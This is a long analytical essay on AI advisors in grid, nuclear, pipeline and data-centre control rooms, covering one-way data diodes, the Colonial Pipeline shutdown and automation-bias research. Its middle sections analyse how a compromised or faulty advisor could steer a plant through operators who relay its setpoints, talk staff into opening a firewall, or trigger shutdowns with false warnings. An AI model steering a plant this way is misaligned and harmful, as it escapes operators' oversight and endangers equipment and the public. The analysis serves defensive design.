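The Swiss case suggests that a human in the loop may not be a stable safeguard. Operators used too little of the tool's advice for it to be worthwhile, so Swissgrid removed the need for them to act on each recommendation. The automatic version doesn't operate breakers, but the reserves it activates come from real equipment, so a mistake could have physical effects before anyone reviewed it.

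The company has a financial reason to keep using the automatic tool. Swissgrid (2026) reports that its procurement costs, excluding some special reserves, fell from CHF 684.5 million in 2024 to CHF 462.6 million in 2025. It credits the drop mainly to better procurement processes and the tool, but does not say how much each contributed.

California ISO, which runs most of California's grid, is testing language models on a more administrative task, handling requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. Staff may have to check a request against hundreds of documents. The tool, Genie, picks out the few documents and paragraphs most likely to matter, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot*.

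Genie's supplier, OATI, runs it in its own private data centres, using the grid operator's internal data. OATI's *Under the Hood of CAISO’s AI Outage Management Pilot* describes Genie as a set of agents that carry out tasks such as extracting information and validating outage records. The agents can act on records but not on the grid. Their work could still affect the grid, because staff use reviews of outage records when they decide whether a line can safely go out of service.

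### A nuclear plant and a gas pipeline

The AI system at Diablo Canyon, California's only operating nuclear plant, searches documents. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, announced in November 2024 that it was installing the system, Neutron Enterprise, made by the startup Atomic Canyon. The companies described the installation as the first on-site use of generative AI at an American nuclear plant, according to World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* (2024).

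Atomic Canyon trained the search models behind Diablo Canyon's AI system on 53 million pages of public Nuclear Regulatory Commission documents, according to Latitude Media's *PG&E deploys nation’s first generative AI model for nuclear at Diablo Canyon*. The models turn each sentence into numbers that represent its meaning, so a search can find a relevant passage even if its wording differs from the query's. In April 2025, the plant was still planning to extend the system to its own instructions and reports.

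A manager quoted in The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) says staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching the plant's records. The manager calls the AI system a "copilot" but not a "decision-maker". Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, said there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant right now.

The system is on the plant's site but not necessarily inside the barrier around the plant's controls. It works with documents rather than live readings, and employees decide what to do with the results. It could influence those decisions by finding the wrong instruction or leaving a condition out of a summary. Executives from both companies told Utility Dive that the system could eventually play a more direct part in construction and operations.

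The AI advisor for TC Energy's American gas pipelines sits well outside the barrier. According to AVEVA, which supplied part of the system, TC Energy combines its pipeline data with machine learning models on Amazon's cloud service. Staff can use the models to evaluate millions of scenarios, get recommendations and make forecasts. The pipelines' control room operators, called gas controllers, use this advice.

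TC Energy wanted to pass on what its experienced controllers know. Its *Better operational decision-making through machine learning* (2021) describes the aim as giving everyone a more consistent knowledge base, "whether they have been in the position for 30 years or one month". The machine-learning models make recommendations, and the controllers run the pipeline. This arrangement would work with a one-way link as long as the controllers read the advice on a screen that is not connected to the control system.

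### How far adoption has gone

These cases differ more in what the software is allowed to do than in who makes the final decision. Only Swissgrid lets the software change how the physical system operates without a person carrying out each change.

| Deployment | Data it uses | Where it runs | What it may do | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port Arthur refinery | Live readings, past alarms, plant diagrams | On the control system | Warn and suggest responses | Operators |
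| TenneT | Grid models and power forecasts | TenneT's data platform, with a separate dashboard | Recommend switching schedules | Operators |
| Swissgrid | Grid imbalances and reserve offers | In-house system | Choose and activate reserves | The software; operators check results |
| California ISO | Outage requests and procedures | Supplier's data centres | Find documents and check records | Staff |
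| Diablo Canyon | Regulator's documents, with plant records planned | On site | Search and summarise | Staff |
| TC Energy | Pipeline operating data | Amazon's cloud | Forecast and recommend | Gas controllers |

Control rooms are using AI advisors, but often as pilots or for a narrow task. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI decision support in high-voltage grid control rooms was "still in its infancy". AI4REALNET, the EU project that funded their study, also developed an AI assistant for grid operators. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes continuing work to move the assistant from simulation to real operation. The assistant's open-source successor, AINETUS, is at the "sandbox" stage, according to LF Energy, which hosts it.

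Tools like GridOptions have spread somewhat further. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the United States using partly developed tools for rearranging grid connections. Not all of these tools use AI. In most cases, a support team runs the simulations and advises the control room, so a recommendation passes through two groups before anything changes. NESO estimates that full automation would probably cost £50 million to £100 million over several years.

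These examples can't show what share of plants use AI advisors. Most come from companies that sell the tools or chose to publicise their projects, and a plant that abandons a pilot has little reason to announce it. Choi also lists confidentiality agreements among the hurdles, because they leave AI developers without grid data for training. The same secrecy probably makes it harder for outsiders to evaluate the tools.

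There is even less public information on how often operators follow the advice. Port Arthur's figure is a minimum, and Swissgrid's account gives no percentage. The TenneT study measured trust, workload and ease of use, and did not include cases where the tool recommended a poor solution.

If operators follow 95 percent of an advisor's recommendations, the advisor may be excellent, or the operators may have stopped checking it. To find out which, a plant would need to record each recommendation, what the operator did, and whether the advice later proved sound. Control systems commonly log operators' commands already, so the main addition would be a matching log of the advice.

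## Does advice that people act on bypass the barrier?

An AI advisor outside a plant can change the process inside it without sending any data inward over the network. Suppose a pipeline company runs an advisor on its office network and sends it sensor readings through an outward data diode. The model uses a pressure reading from a pumping station to recommend a new setpoint, which appears on a separate screen in the control room. An operator types the value into the SCADA software, the PLC adjusts the pump speed, and the pressure changes. The model receives the next reading through the diode and uses it for its next recommendation.

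The model's output affects the pressure, and the pressure affects the model's next output, so there is a feedback loop through a person even though no packet came back through the diode. Strictly speaking, this is not closed-loop control, because a person carries out each change. But if operators enter every value as it arrives, the pressure follows the model's output almost as it would if the model sent its values straight to the PLC, only more slowly.

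Operators have always used outside information such as weather forecasts, but a forecaster cannot steer a pipeline because the weather doesn't depend on what the operators do. An advisor that receives fresh readings can detect the effect of each change and adjust its next recommendation. If a cautious operator enters only half of a recommended increase, the next reading will show that the pressure is still below the model's target, and the model may recommend the other half.

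### What 48 bytes a day can do

This loop needs very little information. In a made-up example, the advisor recommends one of 16 settings every 15 minutes. Each recommendation amounts to four yes-or-no choices, or 4 bits. Over a day's 96 recommendations, the operators carry in at most 384 bits, or 48 bytes, which is about as much as a short sentence of plain text.

At 48 bytes a day, a one-megabyte program would take about 57 years to arrive, which is far too slow for bringing in ordinary software. A very small program might need only weeks, but the operator types each number into a pressure field, and the PLC treats it as a target pressure. Nothing in the plant would collect the numbers and run them as code unless hostile software were already inside.

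Yet 48 bytes is enough to steer the process, because the PLC needs only a target from outside. If the 16 settings run from 50 to 65 bar in steps of one bar, a single recommendation can move the target from one end of the range to the other, and a day's recommendations could produce a slow rise or repeated swings. The number of bits measures how many options the model can choose between and has little to do with the consequences of the choice, so an instruction to stop a pipeline or keep it running carries only one bit.

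The real figure would usually be lower, because a sensible advisor would mostly recommend leaving the setting unchanged. The limit for a plant with 20 such setpoints would be higher, but still less than a kilobyte a day.

These figures apply only to an advisor with a fixed menu. A language model that writes free text could recommend that staff install an update, connect a laptop or open a firewall for troubleshooting. Staff who followed that advice might let software in by another route. A plant that wants the protection of a narrow channel therefore has to restrict both what the advisor can recommend and how its data travels.

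When an advisor is limited to a fixed menu and has no other way in, the barrier blocks several kinds of attack. It keeps out code, so a compromised model cannot rewrite a controller's program or falsify the operators' screens, as Stuxnet did. It also slows the model down, because somebody has to read each recommendation and type it in, whereas the intruders in Ukraine opened breakers while operators watched helplessly. And it prevents hidden access, because every change goes through an operator who knows about it, even if the operator doesn't know why the model recommended it. But the model can still influence which settings the operators choose.

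### Google's move from advice to control

Google's data centres are the best-documented case of a company moving from AI advice to direct AI control. Pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove the heat from the servers, and their most efficient settings change with the weather and the workload. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted energy efficiency. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended settings would keep the data centre within its operating limits.

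In a live test, the system's recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent. A chart of a typical test day shows the site's energy overhead dropping when the recommendations were on and jumping back when they were off. The chart labels the system "ML Control", but the company later said that operators were vetting and carrying out the actions. The test is good evidence that a model can steer industrial equipment through people.

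Two years later, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that the AI now controlled the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, a system in the cloud collected a snapshot of the sensor readings. Its neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system chose the one predicted to use the least energy within its safety limits. It then sent those actions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them and carried them out.

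The idea for the change came from operators' feedback. They had learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They wanted to know whether they could get similar savings without doing the work by hand. At the new system's pace, they would have had to consider a new set of actions 288 times a day.

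The published savings do not show that direct control was more efficient than advice. The automatic system improved on the historical baseline by 12 percent at launch and about 30 percent nine months later, while the earlier test had reported 40 percent. The figures may not be comparable, and Google had confined the automatic system to a narrow range of settings. Direct control more clearly saved operators' time, because they no longer had to approve each action, though they could still take back control at any time.

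An outward diode would have prevented this change, because a plant with one can't turn its advisor into a controller by changing a software setting. Somebody has to install an inward link, which gives managers, security staff and perhaps a regulator a chance to object. The barrier has this advantage even when operators follow all the advice, although managers who want the savings may approve the link.

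DeepMind and Google next tried a similar method in ordinary buildings with Trane Technologies, which supplies building control systems. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) report energy savings of about 9 percent at a university and 13 percent at a commercial complex with shops, flats and a clinic. They compared the AI with Trane's usual controller partly by alternating the two from day to day.

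Every five minutes, the model chose 12 values, including temperature targets and commands to switch equipment on or off. That is 3,456 values a day, or one every 25 seconds, which no operator could reasonably review and enter by hand. Luo and colleagues call these outputs "recommendations", but the building's control software carried them out. A buyer therefore can't tell from the word "recommendation" whether a person makes the decision.

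The trials also strengthened the feedback loop. The engineers retrained the model every day on all the data collected, including the results of its own earlier actions. The model sometimes chose actions whose effects it predicted with less certainty, so that the results could improve later predictions. If an AI advisor worked like this, the operators would be carrying out its experiments, perhaps without realising it. They might reasonably want to know which recommendations were experiments before agreeing to them.

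It is harder to establish how far direct control has spread since then. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Trane work as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) gives other examples, including a system for the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and one that took control of heating and cooling in a large commercial building in Northern Europe in 2020. In 2026, the Japanese companies NTT Data and Daikin announced a trial of AI that adjusts data centre cooling as conditions change, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*.

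Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) describes Google's 2016 result as still the industry's best-known benchmark, but cautions that reported savings may not be a good guide to what other operators can achieve. The Google case is also a poor guide to how many plants will move from advice to control, because Google owned both the model and the equipment, and an overheated server room is usually less dangerous than a ruptured pipeline. But Swissgrid, which runs an electricity grid, also moved from advice to control after its operators, like Google's, found that using the recommendations took too much time.

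### Colonial Pipeline stops its own pumps

The shutdown of Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 shows that information on an office network can lead people to stop a plant, even when no hostile software is known to have reached its controls. The company carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. Criminals encrypted its files and demanded a ransom, and AI played no part in the control room events.

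Colonial Pipeline's chief executive described the shutdown to a House committee in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021). Just before five in the morning on May 7, an employee found a ransom note on a system in the IT network and told the control centre's operations supervisor. The supervisor ordered the pipeline shut down to keep the malware from spreading to the OT network, "if it had not already". Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55, and by 6:10 they had confirmed that all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped. The company restarted the whole system on the evening of May 12.

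The available evidence suggests that the attackers never reached the OT network. *DarkSide Ransomware* (2021), a joint advisory by CISA and the FBI, reported no indication that the attackers had moved to OT systems and said the company had disconnected some of those systems itself. Blount told senators under oath that Mandiant, the security firm investigating the attack, "has not confirmed any evidence" of intruders in the OT network (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). Mandiant's own account to Congress, Carmakal's *Prepared Statement* (2021), says the attackers broke in through an old remote-access profile on April 29 and mentions no compromise of OT.

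It is reasonable to believe that the barrier between the two networks held, but the public has had to rely on the investigators' account, which outsiders cannot check in detail. Idaho National Laboratory's *DarkSide Ransomware Attack on Colonial Pipeline* (2022) notes that nobody had publicly released a technical report on the attack, so its analysts had to rely on public information and on what the same ransomware had done elsewhere. The statements by Blount, Mandiant and the agencies date from the first few months after the attack, and the investigation was still going on when Blount and Mandiant testified.

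Colonial's reason for stopping the pipeline is more disputed. Blount told senators that even a "one percent chance" that the OT network was compromised justified the shutdown, and that the company probably did not know for days whether it had been. But a spokesperson said that Colonial kept its IT and OT strictly separate and had not believed there was a "high risk" of direct harm to OT. Vasquez and Behr (2021), in *Colonial touts cyber ‘best practices.’ It was still hacked*, observed that this left basic questions about why the company had to stop the pipeline.

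According to Mediaite's *Colonial Pipeline Shut Down Distribution Because It Couldn’t Bill Customers*, CNN and the journalist Kim Zetter reported that Colonial had stopped distribution because it could no longer work out what customers owed. Colonial denied that money had played a part. It told Vasquez and Behr that it had restarted the pipeline, apparently before its invoicing system was fully working again. This only weakly supports its denial, because by then there was a fuel shortage and the company was under much more pressure to deliver.

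Whichever explanation is right, people stopped the pipeline because of what had happened on the business network. The ransom note affected the process just as a command to the pumps would have, even though the barrier may have worked as intended.

The resemblance to an AI advisor is limited. The note did not recommend a shutdown, and there is no evidence that the attackers wanted one. They also could not control how the pipeline ran; they had only one crude effect on it, which they probably didn't foresee. An advisor that regularly recommends settings can influence operations much more precisely.

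The Colonial shutdown suggests that false warnings of danger might meet the least resistance. Everyone at the company has the authority to stop work if they believe its systems are unsafe, and Blount praised the staff for doing what they were trained to do. If an advisor falsely warned of a leak or an intrusion, operators with similar training might well stop first and investigate later. That is usually the right habit, but it can be disruptive. Colonial took about 15 minutes to stop its pipeline and more than five days to restart all of it, and a senator said nearly 16,000 petrol stations were without fuel.

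Colonial could operate only small parts of the pipeline by hand. Blount said that many of the people who once ran such systems manually had retired or were about to. According to Verdict, the federal pipeline safety regulator later proposed a $986,000 penalty because Colonial had not planned adequately for a manual shutdown and restart, which the regulator said had contributed to the national effects. The same problem could arise at a plant that comes to rely on an AI advisor. Its operators could still reject the advice, but they would have little to replace it with if nobody remembered how to choose settings without it.

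### Is a person who can refuse a real control?

Many engineers would object to calling any of this a bypass. A diode is meant to keep network traffic out of a plant, and it doesn't prevent a planner from telephoning the control room or an engineer from reading a manual. If useful information from outside counts as a breach, then every plant has been breached, and the word no longer distinguishes safe plants from dangerous ones.

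They can also point out that an operator can ignore a recommendation, whereas a PLC carries out any valid command it receives. The operator may have information that the model and a firewall both lack, for example that a crew is working on the pump or that the sensor has been unreliable since a storm. Operators are also responsible for the result, which gives them a reason to be careful.

A person can also lose confidence in a source. An operator who catches an obviously dangerous recommendation will look much harder at the next one, and the plant may switch the advisor off, so one early refusal can prevent a long series of mistakes. Without this effect, if a faulty advisor made one harmful recommendation a day and the operator had an independent 90 percent chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one got through in a month would be about 96 percent.

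These strong arguments are right about what the diode guarantees, but they are less convincing about safety because they describe what operators can do rather than what they usually do. For example, a planner who studied the replica and telephoned in a new setpoint every 15 minutes, day and night, would have much the same influence as an AI advisor. A cautious plant manager would want to know who the planner was and how often the operators rejected the planner's setpoints.

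The dispute therefore depends on how often operators refuse when they should, which the overall refusal rate does not measure. If one of the day's 96 recommendations would damage a pump, an operator who rejects one in ten at random has only a 10 percent chance of stopping it, even though turning down nine or ten a day looks independent-minded. An operator who rejects only the harmful recommendation prevents the damage while accepting about 99 percent of the advice.

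If operators catch nearly all the harmful recommendations, their review is an effective control, and it would be misleading to say that the advice bypasses the barrier. If they catch few, they do little more than slowly relay the model's recommendations to the controller. The plant is then still protected against code, speed and hidden access, but hardly at all against a bad setpoint within the permitted range.

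At five minutes each, carefully checking 96 recommendations a day for a single setpoint would take an operator eight hours. Many plants could not spare that time, so they would have to ask for fewer recommendations, check them less thoroughly or, like Google, stop asking operators to approve each one.

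## How well do operators check the advice they get?

Since the 1990s, researchers have measured how well people check automated advice, but mostly with students, pilots and doctors. Very little of the evidence comes from control rooms, and results differ so much between tasks that a figure from a hospital may not apply to a plant.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid without checking other evidence. It can lead operators to follow bad advice, which researchers call a commission error. On the pipeline, an advisor with no data about a closed valve might recommend a higher pressure, and the operator might enter it even though a gauge shows that something is wrong. Automation bias can also lead operators to miss a problem that the aid doesn't flag, which is an omission error. For example, the pressure might drift, and the operator might not look because the advisor gave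 no warning. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank, said in a 2026 conference presentation on nuclear safety that "silence is read as evidence".

Asking operators to approve every recommendation addresses only commission errors, in which they follow bad advice. When the advisor misses a problem, there is no recommendation to review, so a plant that relies on approvals may have nobody looking for that problem.

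### An "impossible task"

The classic statement of the difficulty, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates all of the experiments and is mainly about process plants. Bainbridge argues that a computer is installed because it can make some decisions better than the operator, who then has "an impossible task" in monitoring them. The operator cannot check the decisions by making them again, since the computer considers more factors and works faster. At most, the operator can judge whether a decision looks acceptable.

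She also cited vigilance research that found that even highly motivated people cannot spend more than about half an hour watching a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge disapproved of computers that give operators instructions. An operator who only carries them out, she wrote, is acting as a "transducer", a part that converts one kind of signal into another, and the computer could operate a more reliable one. That description fits someone who types in a new setpoint every 15 minutes without considering it. She proposed that the computer make decisions by methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. TenneT's fixed shortlist of switching schedules, which operators review in advance, comes close to this.

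### Measuring the bias

*Ironies of Automation* is an argument with few numbers. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues supplied some through experiments in the 1990s, and published the best known of these in 1999. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the details.

Eighty students flew simulated flights, keeping a target centred with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

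Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the six unannounced events (another passage in the report implies 35 percent), while students without it missed 3 percent. The aided students also followed 65 percent of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. An operator who claims to be sceptical of an advisor may therefore still not be checking its advice. The aided students did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. An aid that causes new mistakes can still be worth having, unless those mistakes wreck the equipment.

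Skitka then tested some remedies on another 144 students, who on average followed 54 percent of the wrong instructions. Three remedies made no difference to either kind of error: adding a second crew member, printing the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and telling students during training that they must verify. Students whose training explained automation bias followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions, compared with 64 percent after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

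The result for crews is discouraging, though the co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems. They were more like busy colleagues than reviewers with time set aside for checking.

Skitka also asked 61 students to imagine supervising a nuclear reactor whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether it was overheating. This time the students saw both sources side by side and were told how reliable each was. They showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they act before looking at other evidence, rather than because they look at it and disbelieve it.

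That is a reason to show a reading from a sensor the advisor does not use next to each recommendation. Students in the reactor study also tended to favour whichever source called for a shutdown, most strongly when doing nothing might release radioactivity. Like the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, this suggests that operators may offer little resistance to false warnings of danger.

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found automation bias in experts as well as beginners and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. They attributed it largely to attention. People check an aid less when other tasks compete for their time, and sometimes they look straight at a contradictory reading without taking it in. The second problem slightly weakens the case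 for side-by-side displays. Skitka's partial success with training suggests that training can still reduce the bias, even if it cannot prevent it.

### Few tests in control rooms

The recent experiment closest to an industrial control room used a simulated formaldehyde plant. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) divided 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups. The first group had a basic alarm system, and the second had one that filtered out less important alarms. The third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI system that detected the fault early, explained its likely consequences and listed the steps for recovery.

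Each participant dealt with three faults. In the two that affected the pressure in a methanol tank, participants with the AI reacted sooner and restored the pressure faster than those with only the alarm filter and on-screen procedures. In the third, the reactor was at risk of overheating while alarms filled the screen, and participants had to keep it running for 18 minutes. The AI made no significant difference here, except that its users acknowledged more alarms. The simple alarm filter did reduce errors during the flood of alarms. With only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the AI, but the results don't support the idea that an advisor helps most when operators are busiest.

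In the first tank scenario, participants with the AI also opened fewer of the plant's written procedures. Amazu and colleagues regard this as a sign of efficient guidance, and it probably is when the advice is correct. But the full procedure is also where an operator would find out that the AI had left out a step. The experiment compared kinds of support and did not test wrong advice, so it does not show how many participants would have noticed such an omission.

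Published experiments that count how often working control room operators follow wrong AI advice are very hard to find for process plants, nuclear plants or grids. The TenneT study of senior grid operators did not include poor recommendations. In nuclear power, *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) still lists as open questions whether operators will trust a language model when it fails and distrust it when it is right. Bye works at the Halden project in Norway, which has studied reactor operators for decades. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) notes that AI models now diagnose plant faults well, but that there has been little discussion of how to present the results to operators.

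The NRC acknowledges that much of its guidance on designing systems for human operators rests on research from other fields, such as aviation and defence, and that only a limited amount comes from experiments in a nuclear setting.

### What medicine can add

Most of the recent measurements come from medicine. The largest effect appears in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

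| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the image themselves, so they had independent evidence. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the cases in which the advice was wrong. The review cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated and made far more errors than a hospital would probably accept.

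Other medical studies found much smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered the accuracy of people reading X-rays by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. The feedback included a heatmap highlighting the areas of the image behind the AI's decision, but this explanation evidently did not stop wrong feedback from misleading some people.

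*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, found automation bias at a rate of about 7 percent. Time pressure did not make it more frequent. It may have made the resulting errors larger, but the experiment produced too few cases to be sure. The pathologists were also reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether the suggestions were right or wrong.

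In both studies that found small effects, people formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's. That may explain part of the difference from the mammogram experiment, although the tasks and error rates also differed. A plant could do the same by asking operators to choose a setpoint before they see the advisor's. They would probably follow bad advice less often, but if they behaved like the pathologists, they would also reject good advice more often.

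Some evidence suggests that professionals working at their own jobs would do better than students. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answer. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The evidence for bias was much weaker in the studies where experts on realistic tasks did show it. Control room operators know their plant and are affected by the results of their decisions, so Skitka's 65 percent is probably too pessimistic for them.

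The mammogram experiment is one reason not to overstate this point. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes another, a study of 450 nursing students and 12 nurses that linked inaccurate AI to bad decisions. The researchers concluded that a good algorithm and brief user training are not enough to make a system safe. They want organisations to test people and the algorithm together, including on cases where the algorithm performs badly.

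Language models may make this problem worse because they can phrase a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a randomised study found that physicians followed a leading language model even when it was wrong, but this does not show that they would have been less likely to follow a less fluent system.

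### The silent alarms of August 2003

The best field evidence on omission errors comes from the blackout of August 14, 2003, which did not involve AI. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) reconstructed the events in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout*.

Shortly after 2:14 that afternoon, the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The operators did not know this and took the lack of alarms to mean nothing was wrong. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and switched off, and no alarm sounded. The company's computer staff had noticed servers failing and restarted them, but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

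Software at the regional grid coordinator, which estimated the condition of the whole grid from thousands of measurements, should have provided a second view. It was out of action for much of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had turned off its automatic runs to fix a problem and forgot to turn them back on. Meanwhile, people outside FirstEnergy were calling to report trouble. When a neighbouring utility called about a line that had briefly tripped, FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it, but they did not conclude that the alarms had failed. They did not realise how little their screens were showing them until about 3:45, and less than half an hour later the failure was spreading across the northeast.

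The blackout shows that trained operators in a working control room can spend well over an hour taking the absence of alarms as a sign that all is well, even while other people are telling them otherwise. A single blackout cannot provide an error rate, and poor tree-trimming and planning also contributed to this one. Bainbridge had asked twenty years earlier who would notice if an alarm system stopped working properly, and nobody in the Ohio control room had been given that job.

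She also suggested that automatic systems should "fail obviously". An AI advisor's screen could show the age of its latest data and raise an alarm if the model stopped running. This would have helped in Ohio, but it would not help if a model was running normally and failed to recognise a problem. Catching that kind of failure requires sensors and alarms that do not depend on the model.

### Eighty-eight bad actions a year

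As a made-up example of commission errors, suppose an advisor makes 20 recommendations a day, 3 percent of them are wrong, and operators catch 60 percent of the wrong ones. The advisor makes 7,300 recommendations a year, of which 219 are wrong. Operators catch about 131 of these and carry out the other 88.

The general formula is:

bad actions = recommendations × share wrong × (1 − share caught)

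| Recommendations a day | Share wrong | Share of wrong ones caught | Bad actions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 60% | 88 |
| 96 | 3% | 60% | 420 |
| 20 | 1% | 60% | 29 |
| 20 | 3% | 90% | 22 |
| 20 | 3% | 35% | 142 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 20% | 88 |

The number of bad actions is proportional to the number of recommendations, the share that are wrong, and the share of wrong ones that operators miss. Raising the share caught from 60 to 90 percent cuts the share missed from 40 to 10 percent, which removes three quarters of the bad actions. The 35 percent row uses the rate at which Skitka's first group of students resisted wrong instructions.

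The last row has half as many errors as the first but the same number of bad actions, because operators catch only 20 percent of the errors. This could happen in practice. If 3 percent of recommendations are wrong, a bad one arrives about every 40 hours. At 0.3 percent, one arrives about every 17 days, and if five crews share the shifts, each crew sees one about every 12 weeks. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring effectively once a system had worked acceptably for a long time. Each check that finds nothing gives them a reason to check less carefully.

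Experiments are badly suited to measuring how well operators catch rare errors, because researchers need plenty of errors to count. The simulated advisor in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of 35 clinicians in emergencies, was wrong a quarter of the time, and the mammogram suggestions were wrong in 30 percent of the later cases. Operators who see an error only a few times a year may well catch a smaller share than people in these studies did.

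This does not mean that a plant should prefer a less accurate advisor. In the example, an advisor that was wrong less than 1.2 percent of the time would lead to fewer than 88 bad actions a year even if nobody checked it. Checking a good advisor is still worthwhile, partly because its accuracy may not last. If a change at the plant or tampering with the model raised its error rate to 20 percent, and operators had stopped checking, they would carry out four bad actions a day until somebody noticed.

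The 88 bad actions a year also have to be compared with the number operators would take without advice. If they made 20 such decisions a day and got 2 percent wrong, they would take 146 bad actions a year, and the advisor would be an improvement. Most bad actions will also be harmless or easy to reverse. But the formula treats every error alike, and an advisor's errors may come in groups. A model that is wrong about how pumps behave will repeat the mistake on every shift and at every plant that uses it, whereas a person who misjudges one pump may get the next one right.

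A second reviewer who independently caught 60 percent of what the operator missed would cut the 88 bad actions to 35. But the total would hardly change if both people looked at the same screen and found the same wrong advice convincing, which is roughly what happened to Skitka's crews. To justify the cost, the reviewer should use different evidence and preferably reach a conclusion before learning the operator's decision.

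### Turning down good advice

People also reject advice they should follow. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process back to manual control. She also cited a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. Swissgrid's operators likewise hardly used their advisor at first.

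In the example, the advisor makes 7,081 correct recommendations a year. If operators wrongly reject 5 percent of them, they lose 354 good recommendations, compared with the 131 bad ones they stop, and nearly three quarters of their rejections are mistakes. A manager who reviewed the rejections would see that operators were usually wrong to overrule the advisor, and might press them to comply. That would recover some of the lost savings but also discourage the rejections that protect the plant. Managers should therefore judge rejections by the harm they prevent as well as by how often they are right.

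### Making it easier to disagree

Warnings are the easiest remedy to apply, and they have a modest effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified images by their proportion of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. People who had been warned that the AI could make mistakes got 32 percent of these images wrong, compared with 35 percent for those who had not been warned. In a later phase the figures were 15 and 24 percent. Even with the warning, people did much worse than those who had no AI, who got 4 percent wrong in the first phase and 6 percent in the later one.

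The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

This gives a plant with an outward data diode a small, accidental advantage. Its operators have to type in each recommended setpoint, so following the advice takes more effort than ignoring it. If a plant installs an inward link and an "accept" button, accepting the advice becomes the easy choice. The designer could compensate by making rejection just as quick, with no form to fill in or reason to select. The plant would then lose some information about why operators disagree, but it could ask them at the end of the shift.

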